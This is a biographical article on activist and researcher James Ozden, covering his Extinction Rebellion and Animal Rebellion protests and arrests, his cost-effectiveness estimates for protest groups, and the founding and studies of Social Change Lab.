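# James Ozden: climate and animal activist, founder of Social Change Lab, and grantmaker

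## Organising with Extinction Rebellion and Animal Rebellion, 2018 to 2021

James Ozden (also written Özden) is a campaigner, researcher and grantmaker who moved from climate protest to farmed animal welfare. He took a master's degree in physics at University College London, joined the climate group Extinction Rebellion in late 2018 and helped to run its animal-focused offshoot, Animal Rebellion, from August 2019. In 2021 he did a training programme for charity founders. He then set up Social Change Lab, a small nonprofit that studies protest, and led it for about two years before becoming director of philanthropy at Mobius, a family office (a private firm that manages a wealthy family's money). According to *James Özden*, a staff page from the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, he joined the organisation in May 2026 and is a senior program associate for farm animal welfare.

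Before 2021, Ozden practised nonviolent direct action, which is disruptive protest such as a blockade or occupation, often at the risk of arrest. Extinction Rebellion and Animal Rebellion are both social movement organisations, meaning named, organised groups within a wider movement. Most of Ozden's work since 2021 belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

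### Two groups and their demands

Extinction Rebellion grew out of Rising Up!, a network of activists formed in 2016 that included Roger Hallam and Gail Bradbrook. In *Extinction Rebellion*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook on climate action, Carvalho and Gardner trace the plan to a strategy paper that Hallam wrote in December 2017. Hallam conceded that most people might switch off on hearing the truth about the climate, but argued that between 1 and 5 per cent would be frightened enough to act, and that the campaign should ask them to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison. About 1,000 people gathered outside Parliament at the end of October 2018 to hear a "Declaration of Rebellion". The group demanded that government and media tell the truth about the crisis, that the country reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, and that a citizens' assembly take the key decisions on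 climate policy.

Animal Rebellion followed in May 2019. Ozden recalls that its founders first called it "XR Animal", and that Extinction Rebellion declined to let it use the XR name because it thought animal farming was too controversial. The group wanted an end to animal farming and fishing, and a plant-based food system in the UK by 2025. It now calls itself Animal Rising.

### From the bridges to Smithfield

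Ozden first joined an Extinction Rebellion action on 17 November 2018, when a friend invited him to help block five bridges in central London. Until then he had attended only a handful of protests, some of which just involved handing out leaflets about factory farming. In *James on Changed My Mind, talking about disruptive protests and social movements*, an interview with another podcast that he shared on his own, How I Learned to Love Shrimp, he remembers hiding in a coffee shop until the signal came to rush onto the road, and then being surprised by the dancing and singing.

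News reports support his account of the scale and mood. EcoWatch's *6,000 Climate Activists Block 5 London Bridges, Demand Urgent Action* (2018) described a festive crowd, and Quartz's *Thousands of Britons shut down London's iconic bridges to protest climate change* put the turnout at several thousand. Extinction Rebellion (2018) reported that Lambeth Bridge closed at 11:01 am with about 500 people on it. EcoWatch, citing the BBC, gave 82 arrests, while Democracy Now!'s *London* (2018) gave 85. Ozden was first arrested eleven months later.

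Extinction Rebellion had almost no paid staff and gave people responsibility quickly. When Ozden asked for something to do, organisers put him and one other person in charge of building the group in five Eastern European countries he had never visited. His own account is the only source for this, and he doesn't name the countries or describe any results. He tells the story to explain the group's appeal, which was that strangers trusted him with something large. Extinction Rebellion did spread fast in those months. Carvalho and Gardner record simultaneous protests in at least 34 other countries during its two-week occupation of central London in April 2019.

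Ozden was volunteering on a ship for Sea Shepherd, a marine conservation group, when he heard that Animal Rebellion needed people. He came back from Mexico in August 2019, moved into a small house with seven or eight others, and became logistics coordinator for the group's first large action, an occupation of Smithfield, London's wholesale meat market. The group wanted to turn it into a fruit and vegetable market. That meant printing a thousand flags, ordering the produce, finding market tables and moving everything across London several times, while recruiting people to take over transport, food and accommodation.

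The protest was much smaller than planned. *Animal rights protesters aim to block Smithfield deliveries* (Finch, 2019) reported that activists meant to stop deliveries for a fortnight, and Farmers Weekly's *Activists target UK's biggest meat market* reported that the group had promised 10,000 people. According to the BBC's *Animal Rebellion blockade London's Smithfield Market*, up to 400 people took part and the protest lasted 18 hours. It was also milder than the word "blockade" suggests. The City of London Corporation, which owns the building, had agreed to the protest. Traders had advance warning, the loading bays stayed clear, and police arrested one man, who had unfurled a banner on the roof. A trader with 58 years at the market still complained that the protest disrupted the whole meat trade. Afterwards the activists joined Extinction Rebellion's occupations elsewhere in the city.

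### Arrests, newspapers and McDonald's

T-VINE's May 2021 profile, *British Turkish activist James Ozden takes aim at McDonald’s*, describes his first three arrests. Police arrested him on Horseferry Road in Westminster during the October 2019 protests and charged him with obstructing the highway. In July 2020 he helped dye the Trafalgar Square fountains red and was charged with criminal damage. He was arrested a third time on the night of 4 to 5 September 2020, when about 50 people put up bamboo structures outside a printworks in Broxbourne, Hertfordshire, that produced the Sun, the Times, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph.

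He admitted taking part in all three protests but pleaded not guilty to all three charges. In the printworks case, St Albans Magistrates' Court found him and five others guilty of wilfully obstructing the highway. The judge noted that the demonstration was peaceful and caused no damage. Ozden received a 12-month conditional discharge, meaning he would face no further penalty unless he reoffended in that time, and had to pay £150 in costs and a £22 surcharge. T-VINE did not report the outcome of the other two charges. At the hearing over his first arrest, he had told the court that he felt he "had no other choice", and pointed to the civil rights movement and the suffragettes.

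By 2021 Animal Rebellion had shifted its protests from public spaces to companies. On 22 May it blocked all four of McDonald's UK distribution centres, in Hemel Hempstead, Basingstoke, Coventry and Heywood, and demanded a fully plant-based menu by 2025. Ozden was a spokesman, and JOE (2021) places him at the Coventry site. DW's *Animal rights group blocks UK McDonald's sites* (2021) reported around 50 protesters, while Ozden said there were about 100 and estimated that they had held up 1,900 lorries and supplies to 1,300 restaurants. In a conference talk abstract that September, *How to organize effective and ambitious non-violent direct action*, Ozden (2021) wrote that the blockades lasted 19 to 30 hours and that hundreds of restaurants had to close for lack of stock. McDonald's confirmed much less. A spokeswoman apologised to customers for "any disappointment caused" and said the company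 was still assessing the impact.

BreakingNews.ie's *Arrests after animal rights activists blockade UK McDonald’s depots* reported that police made 14 arrests that weekend. According to Farmers Weekly's *14 vegan activists charged following McDonald’s protests*, prosecutors charged 14 people over the blockades at Basingstoke and Hemel Hempstead, but no one over those at the other two sites.

In July the group spent three days outside a Scunthorpe factory that makes burgers for McDonald's. Protesters said the plant could not operate on the Thursday or the Friday. Police arrested seven protesters, according to The Independent's *Seven Animal Rebellion protestors arrested during blockade at McDonald’s Factory* (2021). BBC's *McDonald's blockade* again names Ozden as spokesman and says police reported eleven more people for summons.

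Profiles of Ozden differ on how senior he was. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he lists himself as "Director & Strategy lead" at Animal Rebellion and as a member of Extinction Rebellion UK's strategy team. The International Animal Rights Conference's *James Ozden*, from 2021, says more loosely that he "played a role" in developing strategic goals for both groups. Coefficient Giving's page says he ran a campaigning organisation but doesn't name it. Animal Rebellion had about fifteen people working more or less full-time for living expenses, so it probably had little use for fixed titles.

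### The theory of disruption and the 3.5% figure

Ozden and his colleagues believed that governments act when inaction causes them enough trouble. They regularly contrasted their approach with the march against the Iraq war, which drew an enormous crowd but changed nothing. Extinction Rebellion argued that the march had disrupted too little. Ordinary marches also struggle to get press coverage because editors have seen them before. The group looked to Gandhi, the American civil rights movement and Otpor, the Serbian youth movement that helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević, as precedents. Ozden says he believed at the time that mass protest worked and that more of it brought more results, with almost no diminishing returns, a view he has since dropped.

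The theory also included a target for participation, based on a finding by Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, that no nonviolent campaign in a large historical dataset had failed once it had mobilised 3.5 per cent of the population. In the UK that meant between two and three million people, which seemed achievable to activists who saw how many people there worried about the climate. Extinction Rebellion's American website said the research "shows conclusively" that governments concede or collapse at that level, and one of its videos displayed the words "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020), a critique by an Extinction Rebellion member in New Zealand, cites both examples.

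The dataset, which Chenoweth built with Maria Stephan, covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede from a state. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within a short, fixed period and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Chenoweth derived the 3.5 per cent figure after the book came out, while preparing a workshop for activists, and made it famous in a 2013 TEDx talk. Matthews thinks the talk helped spread the number without the data behind it, which only readers of the book would see.

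Extinction Rebellion wanted new climate policy from elected governments, and the dataset has no campaign of that kind. Matthews found no environmental campaign in it, no strike for better pay, and no nonviolent campaign from the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. There is also little reason to expect the mechanism to work the same way in a democracy. An autocrat facing a mass movement tends to use repression, which can turn soldiers and officials against the regime. Elected governments can instead accept a few demands to weaken the rest, offer the movement's leaders a position, or move the dispute into consultation. By Matthews's figures, the climate strike of 27 September 2019 brought out 170,000 people in New Zealand, exactly 3.5 per cent of the population. Greenpeace's local branch announced that this was "enough to change our world", but it was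 a single day's turnout in a democracy, very different from the campaigns that toppled governments in the data.

The rule fit Animal Rebellion no better. A PBS commentary (2023) lists animal cruelty among the causes the researchers left out because success is so hard to define. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that had treated the rule almost as dogma, also concluded that the rule fit its own movement poorly.

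Chenoweth had been cautious well before most of this criticism appeared. Asked in a 2016 radio interview whether the findings held for campaigns on economic justice or gender rights, Chenoweth answered that "we don't know yet". Chenoweth's 2020 paper *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* gave fuller warnings. The figure describes past movements and does not prescribe a target for new ones. It is a tendency rather than a law, since Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most of the nonviolent movements that won never reached 3.5 per cent. A web page from Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth's own institution, wrongly describes the rule as the observation that most successful movements reached the figure.

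It is also unclear whether reaching 3.5 per cent causes a movement to succeed. Chenoweth's figure counts people at a single peak event, and a crowd of that size usually reflects much wider support built up over years. Commons Library, an archive for campaigners, quotes Chenoweth's warning that nobody knows whether the rule will hold "once people consciously attempt to reach the threshold", since the movements in the data had never heard of it. Rupert Read, an Extinction Rebellion spokesperson, similarly argued to activists in Sheffield in December 2019 that those movements set out to win over their countries, and that the 3.5 per cent was a side effect. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks under what circumstances so many people could protest peacefully. Conditions have also worsened for the kind of campaign the data covers. Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the page of Chenoweth's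 research group, reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010.

The number remains popular despite these criticisms. One organiser said in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that it had become "kind of a golden rule" among activists. Matthews accepts that the research Extinction Rebellion drew on still gives some reason to favour nonviolence and broad, diverse movements in democracies too, though it offers no direct evidence for either there.

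Ozden now calls the criticism "very valid" and says treating the figure as a hard rule was "silly in retrospect". He says it was easy to dismiss at the time because critics rarely proposed alternatives. Complaints about who was being disrupted had more effect, and he cites them as a reason both groups moved on to oil refineries and McDonald's depots. The new targets brought media coverage but no change in policy. He thinks it was naive to expect national policy to shift so fast.

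### Why he left

By his own count, police arrested Ozden 11 times. T-VINE's profile covers three of those arrests, and he describes two more from the summer of 2021. The first came during the G7 summit in Cornwall that June, when police stopped him and other activists driving to the beach in a Beetle painted as a McDonald's car. Animal Rebellion members complained of heavy policing there, and one told Liberty Investigates' *G7 police arrest 15 activists* that officers had stopped and searched almost every car that left. A few weeks later, Ozden joined a protest in Westminster, although his bail conditions barred him from the area. An inspector recognised him despite his hat and face mask and arrested him. Ozden says a judge later agreed that the bail condition was unlawful. He remembers no single moment of doubt, but a police officer now knew his face and full name, and that made him think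 hard about what to do next.

Court costs were adding up, and each further arrest raised the likely penalty, which could now include community service or prison. The work also wore people out. Activists lived together, talked about little else and got by on expenses below the minimum wage. Ozden estimates that the average person lasted about a year. When he left after two years, he was the only member of the full-time team who had been there for the October 2019 protests. He also admits that some actions had become about the thrill. Leaving was hard because many of his closest friends were in the movement.

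By his account, the groups' track records mattered most. He regards Extinction Rebellion as extremely successful because the UK and many councils declared a climate emergency and public opinion shifted. He would soon try to estimate its effect on emissions. Carvalho and Gardner say only that such declarations followed the group's activities, not that the group caused them. Animal Rebellion had campaigned for two years and won media coverage, but had achieved nothing comparable for animals. He was also curious about ways of creating change that he had never tried.

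Ozden applied for a few jobs and then won a place on the Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program, a two-month course in starting a charity. Animal welfare was one of its topics that year. He told his colleagues at Animal Rebellion that he might not come back. The course's founder advised participants against taking on anything else, but Ozden kept organising, and during the Scunthorpe blockade he joined calls with his fellow trainees on almost no sleep.

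## Joining effective altruism and making the case for funding protest

In the summer of 2021, Ozden joined a course run by Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and trains people to found them. FundsforNGOs, a funding-listings website, described it as a free online course running from 28 June to 27 August and covering management, fundraising and impact analysis. Trainees practised on real projects and could choose from a list of charity ideas, which that year included improving the welfare of farmed shrimp. Charity Entrepreneurship received over 2,000 applications, and 27 people from 16 countries graduated. It announced five new charities and $537,000 in grants. Other graduates went to work for existing organisations.

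In his interview with the podcast Changed My Mind, which he shared on How I Learned to Love Shrimp, Ozden calls the two months "a good test" and says he was lucky to find such an easy way out of full-time activism. He still saw his activist friends and went to demonstrations. For his next project, he used the methods effective altruists use to compare charities to assess whether Extinction Rebellion had been worth the money. He was writing up the answer by August 2021 and published it late that year on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post of about 20,000 words.

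### What the post argued

Ozden sorted his claims by how firmly he held them. He was confident that nonviolent protest can influence public opinion and policy, that public opinion matters a good deal in policy change, and that effective altruists had given social movements too little thought.

He was less sure of his claims about funding. He suggested that the best protest groups could do more good per pound than the projects effective altruists already supported, and gave a 30 per cent chance that two person-years of research would uncover such opportunities. He wanted donors to spend more on new protest groups, even though most would fail, because a rare success might be very large. He also thought donors should back several routes to change at once, in case one failed. He was least certain about an incubator for protest groups, modelled on the course he had just taken.

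He proposed that effective altruists fund protest groups less than a year or two old. In his experience, six to eight committed people could prepare a launch in a year for under £100,000. Few foundations would pay for that stage, but a successful group could raise money from the public after launching. He did not want effective altruists to fund large existing movements such as Extinction Rebellion or Black Lives Matter, move £1 million or more into protest, or support violence. He thought protest might suit animal welfare, pandemic prevention, nuclear risk and voting reform, and mentioned AI risk in passing.

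Ozden relied on a small body of research for the claims he held strongly. Wouters and Walgrave found that protests affected how important Belgian politicians thought an issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. In an American experiment with 1,421 participants, Bugden found that climate protest raised support among Democrats and independents without lowering it among Republicans. Ozden took this as evidence against a backfire effect, in which protest reduces public support for its own cause. He acknowledged that both studies were weakened by participants knowing they were being tested. He also cited Chenoweth's 3.5 per cent figure, but by now he listed its limits alongside it.

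### Estimating what Extinction Rebellion achieved

In the post, Ozden estimated Extinction Rebellion UK's cost-effectiveness, meaning the good achieved per unit of money spent. He counted the group's central spending from its launch in July 2018 to May 2019, which came to £503,513. His median estimate was that each pound had avoided 16 tonnes of greenhouse gas. He put this at 12 times the figure for the Clean Air Task Force, an American policy group that effective altruists often recommended to climate donors. That implies about 1.3 tonnes per pound for the Task Force. His range ran from 0.4 to 32 times, so Extinction Rebellion might have been less cost-effective than the Task Force. He had spent about 25 hours on the analysis and was 60 per cent confident in the result.

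He looked at four policy changes and had to judge what fraction of each to credit to Extinction Rebellion.

| Policy change | Credit given to Extinction Rebellion | Result per pound spent |
|---|---|---|
| Councils' earlier net-zero dates | 10–50%, median 30% | 0.23–340 tonnes, median 31 |
| National target of a 78% emissions cut by 2035 | 1–10% | 0.1–4.3 tonnes |
| 2050 net-zero law | In 5 of 100 worlds without the group, the UK misses the date by two years | 0–24 tonnes |
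| More government climate finance | 0.1–5%, median 1% | £7.70–£387 of public spending |

The councils mattered most to Ozden's estimate. None had declared a climate emergency before Extinction Rebellion launched, and 300 of 404 had done so by the time he wrote. Many also set net-zero dates of 2030 or earlier. Ozden assumed that 90 of them would reach net zero by 2040 instead of 2050, and credited the group with 30 per cent of the emissions saved over those ten years. But councils control only part of what their areas emit. According to Ozden's source, their direct emissions are 2 to 5 per cent of the local total, and they have "strong influence" over another 33 per cent. The saving could vary nearly twentyfold depending on how much of that influence is counted, and Extinction Rebellion's share of the credit is a further uncertainty.

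For the national target, he compared the new goal of a 78 per cent cut by 2035 with the old one of 68 per cent by 2030. He calculated that the old target was equivalent to 74 per cent by 2035, which left a gain of four percentage points. But a straight line from 68 per cent in 2030 to net zero in 2050 would reach 76 per cent by 2035, which would halve the gain. The government announced the new target in April 2021, almost two years after Ozden stopped counting Extinction Rebellion's spending, so his estimate includes the later benefit but leaves out whatever the group spent in between.

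Ozden argued that protest had brought the 2050 law forward, giving the country a head start and making ministers more afraid of missing the deadline. Parliament passed the law in June 2019, only two months after the April protests, and he acknowledged that it might already have been on its way.

### The climate finance calculation

Climate finance here means the money Britain gives poorer countries to cut emissions and cope with a changing climate. The government budgeted £3.87 billion for the five years to 2016, £5.8 billion for the next five and £11.6 billion for the five after that. Ozden assumed that without Extinction Rebellion the budget would still have risen by as much as it had the time before, about £1.93 billion. (He wrote £2.03 billion, but the rest of his sum uses the correct figure.) That left £3.87 billion of extra spending to explain, and he credited the group with 1 per cent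 of it:

£3.87 billion × 1% ÷ £0.5 million ≈ £77 of public money for each pound spent

If Extinction Rebellion deserves credit for 0.1 per cent of the extra spending, it moved £7.70 for every pound it spent. If it deserves credit for 5 per cent, it moved £387. The result is proportional to this share, which is the only number in the calculation that Ozden had to judge for himself. Because the extra spending was more than 7,000 times the group's own, almost any share makes protest look like a bargain. A share of 0.013 per cent would be enough for the group to have moved as much money as it spent.

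His evidence for these shares was thin. More than a year earlier, he had talked to two civil servants, one of them at the department responsible for climate policy. Both were confident that Extinction Rebellion had made government climate policy more ambitious. He also reports that after the April 2019 protests the department commissioned an internal study of how hard it would be to reach net zero by 2025, which suggests officials were paying attention. But neither civil servant had worked on the policies he was assessing, and Extinction Rebellion hardly ever talked about climate finance. He couldn't tell from these conversations whether the right share was 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent or zero.

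Ozden worked through questions that Founders Pledge, which advises donors, asks about policy groups, including who else was active and whether the government would have acted anyway. Rival explanations included Greta Thunberg's growing school strikes, a grave October 2018 report from the UN's climate science panel, David Attenborough's climate documentaries, and Britain's preparations to host the 2021 UN climate summit. In the group's favour, he argued that no one else was mobilising large numbers of adults or demanding a climate emergency declaration.

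### Doubts and objections

Ozden warned readers that he had spent two and a half years in the groups he was now assessing. Late in the project he read *The Scout Mindset*, a book about motivated reasoning, and realised that he had been asking "Can I believe this?" of evidence he liked, when he should have asked whether he had to believe it. He revised his attribution shares several times, cutting them to well below his original figures. He also listed costs he had left out, including volunteers' unpaid time, local groups' spending and any harm the protests had done.

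Criticism of the Sunrise Movement, an American youth climate group, had also weakened his belief in some movements. The group's annual income had grown from $50,000 to $15 million in four years, and critics argued that further donations would achieve little. Ozden accepted the same point about Extinction Rebellion, which he thought had stopped being a good use of donors' money by June 2019.

A commenter who had read only the summary noticed that this concession affects his headline comparison. The figure for Extinction Rebellion was an average over all its spending, but a donor choosing between charities needs to know what the next pound will do. The commenter also thought Ozden was overconfident because even the pessimistic scenarios in his spreadsheet showed emissions falling.

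Another reader, Henry, objected to Ozden's remark that Extinction Rebellion's "huge popularity" had helped to sway councils. In YouGov's ratings of well-known British charities, 38 per cent of people disliked the group, and only the far-right English Defence League did worse. Ozden agreed that he should have written "fame", but replied that the important question was whether people became more concerned about the climate, and polling suggested they had. He said the share of credit he gave the group for swaying councils rested mainly on its demand for net zero by 2025 and its 200 to 300 local branches. Henry found the polling persuasive. He had also warned that openly endorsing the group could have damaged effective altruism's reputation. Ozden said he had always imagined supporting it behind the scenes, but a third reader pointed out that secret funding would look worse if it came to light.

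A reader called Herbie made the most basic criticism, that the estimates relied too heavily on guesses. He wrote that a net-zero pledge made a year earlier might not bring net zero forward, and that Extinction Rebellion might have benefited from public concern that was already rising. Ozden replied that the work was nowhere near rigorous enough to direct tens of millions of pounds, but that it had been useful to him because he had started out unsure whether the group had done any good. He trusted the overall pattern more than any single number, since four "independent" estimates had all come out fairly high. But one person chose the attribution shares for all four and divided by the same spending figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than he suggested.

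Several readers asked how often protest groups succeed, since Ozden had studied one of the most successful in recent memory. Rose, a historian by training, doubted that even 1 in 100 new movements would take off. Ozden put the odds of matching Extinction Rebellion at 0.1 to 1 per cent. He guessed that Animal Rebellion had been 1 to 10 per cent as successful as Extinction Rebellion, and thought the odds of matching it were closer to 10 per cent.

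He didn't apply those odds to his estimate, but the calculation is simple. At 16 tonnes per pound, Extinction Rebellion avoided about 8 million tonnes in total. A £100,000 grant with a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of producing another group like it would avoid, on average, 0.08 to 0.8 tonnes per pound. The chance of a smaller success on Animal Rebellion's scale adds about the same again. Before counting the new group's later spending, the total is 0.16 to 1.6 tonnes per pound, against roughly 1.3 for the Clean Air Task Force, the charity Ozden used for comparison. On his own numbers, starting new protest groups beats that charity only near the top of the range.

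He soon lowered the main estimate too. In a 2022 report, Social Change Lab, the research group he founded next, put Extinction Rebellion's effect at 0.1 to 71 tonnes per pound, with a median of 8, half his original figure. The group called the estimate "our most uncertain finding" and urged caution in using it.

### A critic and defender of effective altruism

By now Ozden was posting regularly on the forum, sometimes critically. Ozden (2022) argued in *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* that generous pay would attract people who cared less about doing good. They would then choose research topics and hire colleagues, and the movement could slowly drift. He worried about salaries above $150,000, or more than 120 per cent of the market rate. One remedy he discussed was to pay up to 80 per cent of what a company would offer, and a smaller share for the best-paid jobs. He drew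 on his activist years, when he had lived on about £800 a month because the work seemed so important.

Ozden called the argument speculative, and a commenter named Stefan challenged its central assumption. Stefan wrote that many people in the wider charity world accept low pay without caring which projects do the most good, while some committed effective altruists would turn down a low salary. In his research with Lucius Caviola, generosity and concern for effectiveness were only weakly related. If that holds among job applicants, low pay would be a poor way to select the people Ozden wanted.

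Five months later, on 24 November 2022, Ozden defended the movement on his blog, *Understanding Social Change*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, and newspaper columns had used the scandal to attack the whole movement because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors. Ozden condemned Bankman-Fried but rejected the charge that rich donors simply fund their pet projects. His main example was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who had said that his foundation, Open Philanthropy, had never funded anyone he personally referred to it. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, where Ozden now works.

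One donor's account of himself is limited evidence, and Ozden conceded that power might merely have passed from donors to their grantmakers. He also put off answering two other criticisms. One of them, that effective altruism tinkers with a bad system instead of changing it, was the criticism closest to his own past. He told readers that most of his friends were committed anti-capitalists, that he had "some anarchist leanings" himself, and that effective altruist funders were paying for his research on movements. He ended by asking the critics what they were building instead, much as he and his fellow activists used to answer critics of Extinction Rebellion.

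Some effective altruists, in turn, were uneasy about being connected with protest groups. One commenter said that effective altruism should reject protests that block roads, and worried about its members being linked to Extinction Rebellion or Just Stop Oil, a newer climate protest group. Ozden replied that Martin Luther King's protests had also inconvenienced people, and that very few people belonged to both effective altruism and these groups.

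That same month he signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public, lifelong promise to give at least 10 per cent of one's income to effective charities. He had held off while activist groups were paying him a few hundred pounds a month. When he wrote about the pledge in February 2024, he cited Peter Singer's argument that if we would ruin our clothes to save a child drowning in front of us, we should also give up luxuries to save children far away. A fixed percentage also stopped him from feeling that he ought to give away everything he could spare.

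In 2023 he gave away about £3,000 and set aside another £2,000. His largest gift was £1,500 to an acquaintance running for Parliament, and most of the rest went to animal charities. By then he was managing grants at Mobius, so he planned to use his own money for things his employer couldn't or wouldn't fund, such as political campaigns and grassroots activism.

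## Founding and running Social Change Lab

Ozden's estimate for Extinction Rebellion depended heavily on his own judgement, and he looked for better evidence. He founded Social Change Lab in London in November 2021 to find out whether protest could compete with the projects that effective altruists already funded. A grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund covered its costs until mid-2022.

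When Social Change Lab introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had two full-time staff, Ozden and Sam Glover. Glover had recently finished a master's degree in democracy and comparative politics, and his thesis used Twitter data to study how legislators respond to Eurosceptic pressure in their constituencies. Neither was an academic, and they warned that they would take longer than specialists to understand the research. They hoped to help donors decide whether to fund protest groups, and to help the groups choose better tactics. They planned to assess how useful their work had been as the grant ran out, and to stop if it had helped less than they hoped.

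They started by asking funders what would change their minds. Grantmakers at eight effective altruist institutions disagreed about which kinds of research they would find useful. Those who funded animal work were keener on case studies, because so little of the existing research on protest dealt with animals.

Ozden and Glover also reviewed more than 60 academic studies. They found fairly good evidence that protest can have short-term effects in North America and Western Europe, typically moving public opinion or votes by 2 to 5 per cent. They found mixed evidence on policy, and very little on long-term effects or on poorer countries. Ozden told a reader that he and Glover had not searched the literature systematically, so they may have missed relevant studies.

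### The case to donors

In April 2022, the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, a magazine about philanthropy and nonprofits, published Ozden's article "Protest Movements Could Be More Effective Than the Best Charities". He argued that donors should support protest groups, and that even famous ones receive far less money than established charities in the same field, sometimes 1% as much or less.

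About two weeks later, Ozden added several qualifications in *How effective are protests?*, a post on his blog. Black Lives Matter had raised about $90 million in 2020, three times the income of the largest American civil rights organisation. Johannes Ackva had also pointed out to him that a group with little money is underfunded only if more money would let it achieve much more. Ozden thought some groups met this condition, such as Extinction Rebellion, which had run out of money and lost 200 paid volunteers.

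The last qualification is in some tension with the article's title. Ozden was not sure there were any outstanding climate or animal protest groups to give to at the time. He instead recommended training, incubators and research into strategy, a category that includes his own lab. A staff member at Giving Green, which recommends climate charities to donors, told him that it liked protest as a method but had also struggled to find American climate groups to recommend.

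### The 2022 report

In July 2022 Ozden and Glover published *Protest movements: How effective are they?*, the result of six months' work. They combined several methods because no single method can reliably show what a protest caused.

| Method | What the lab found |
|---|---|
| Literature review: voting | Shifts of about 1 to 6 percentage points across four movements |
| Literature review: public opinion | Shifts of 2 to 10 per cent |
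| Literature review: public debate | A year after most of the Black Lives Matter protests, interest in ideas they had promoted was up to ten times its earlier level |
| UK polling | No backfire effect, and weak evidence of a 2.6-point rise in willingness to join climate activism |
| Interviews with academics and movement experts | Large protests can give politicians a credible signal of public opinion |
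| Interviews with policymakers | Some thought most movements had little impact, but named a few that had changed UK policy significantly, mainly on animal welfare and climate |

The report also contained the lower estimate of Extinction Rebellion's cost-effectiveness. For the polling, the lab surveyed a new sample of the public at each of three points around a disruptive climate campaign. Only 18 per cent of people supported the protests, but support for climate policies did not fall. The 2.6-point rise in willingness to take part in climate activism would amount to 1.7 million more people, though the lab gave the survey the lowest of its three weightings when drawing its conclusions.

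Social Change Lab focused on movements with at least 1,000 active participants and deliberately chose unusually influential ones, because it wanted to learn what protest can achieve and assumed that most protest achieves little. This matched Ozden's earlier case for funding many new groups in the hope of a rare success. The lab judged the best movements to be at least ten times as cost-effective as an ordinary one. Its figures therefore describe what a donor gains by funding a movement that succeeds, but not how often funded movements succeed, which the lab left for later work.

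Ozden had also become less enthusiastic about new climate groups in Britain. He told a reader that general awareness-raising was worth less there than it had been three or four years earlier, because most people were already concerned. He was unsure whether he would launch more such groups even if doing so took no effort. He saw more promise in campaigns against particular projects, such as new oil and gas fields.

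### A critic's objections

A forum user called Jacob spent about three hours on the research and wrote that it had not changed his mind at all because its flaws were so severe.

Jacob objected to how the report rated evidence. It counted a claim as weakly supported if it had up to two sound studies behind it, moderately supported with three to six, and strongly supported with seven or more. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would show a significant effect by chance, which would count as strong evidence under the lab's rule. Ozden replied that the report was badly worded, and that he and Glover had considered the share of studies supporting a claim. On voting, four of the five studies they found showed a significant effect, and the fifth showed one in some settings. He put the chance of five false positives in a row at 0.0003 per cent, though the correct figure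 is about 0.00003 per cent. The calculation also assumes there were no other, unpublished studies, and Ozden accepted that there was some publication bias.

They also disagreed about the polling. Jacob argued that a wave of climate protest might make people feel they ought to express support for climate action, which could hide a real backfire effect. Ozden thought this unlikely when so few people approved of the protests. Jacob answered that someone can dislike protesters and still feel obliged to sound concerned about the climate. That seems right. Surveying new people each time does not solve the problem, because the pressure to give the approved answer may change between surveys.

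Jacob also worried about the phrase "unusually influential". If the lab had picked movements because they succeeded, it would naturally find that protest works. Ozden said the lab had not excluded any study for finding no effect, and that academics mostly study large movements. This answered the suspicion of cherry-picking, but the evidence still came mainly from prominent movements.

A fourth complaint was about the confidence scale, which labelled low percentages "highly uncertain". Jacob pointed out that someone who is 1 per cent confident that protest has a large effect is nearly certain that it does not. Ozden considered this a matter of wording and said other readers had understood the scale.

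Ozden offered to pay Jacob or another qualified reviewer for a fuller critique. Jacob accepted several of Ozden's explanations and edited the original comment to say that parts of the work now seemed somewhat more credible, but still thought the conclusions were "overconfident given the methods". Ozden expected the report to shift readers' views only slightly or moderately.

### Just Stop Oil and the radical flank effect

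The lab's best-known study examined the radical flank effect, which is the effect of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might discredit the whole cause. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) had reported two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate. In both, the presence of a radical group increased support for a moderate one. The lab wanted to see whether a real campaign would have the same effect.

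Social Change Lab got the chance to run its study in November 2022, when it learned in advance that Just Stop Oil planned to disrupt the M25, the motorway around London. From 7 to 11 November, activists climbed the gantries over the road, often only one or two to a gantry, and stopped traffic. The polling company YouGov had surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November and surveyed 1,415 of them again from 14 November. The study's moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity.

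Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, which the lab equated to 1.75 million people. The researchers linked the rise to the protest by finding that it was larger among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown. For each extra point of awareness on the survey's scale, identification with Friends of the Earth rose by 0.14 points and support by 0.09. Links that strong would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

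These effects are small. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Multiplied by the figures above, that rise accounts for about a third of the average increases in support and in identification with Friends of the Earth. It would therefore be wrong to credit the protest with all 1.75 million people.

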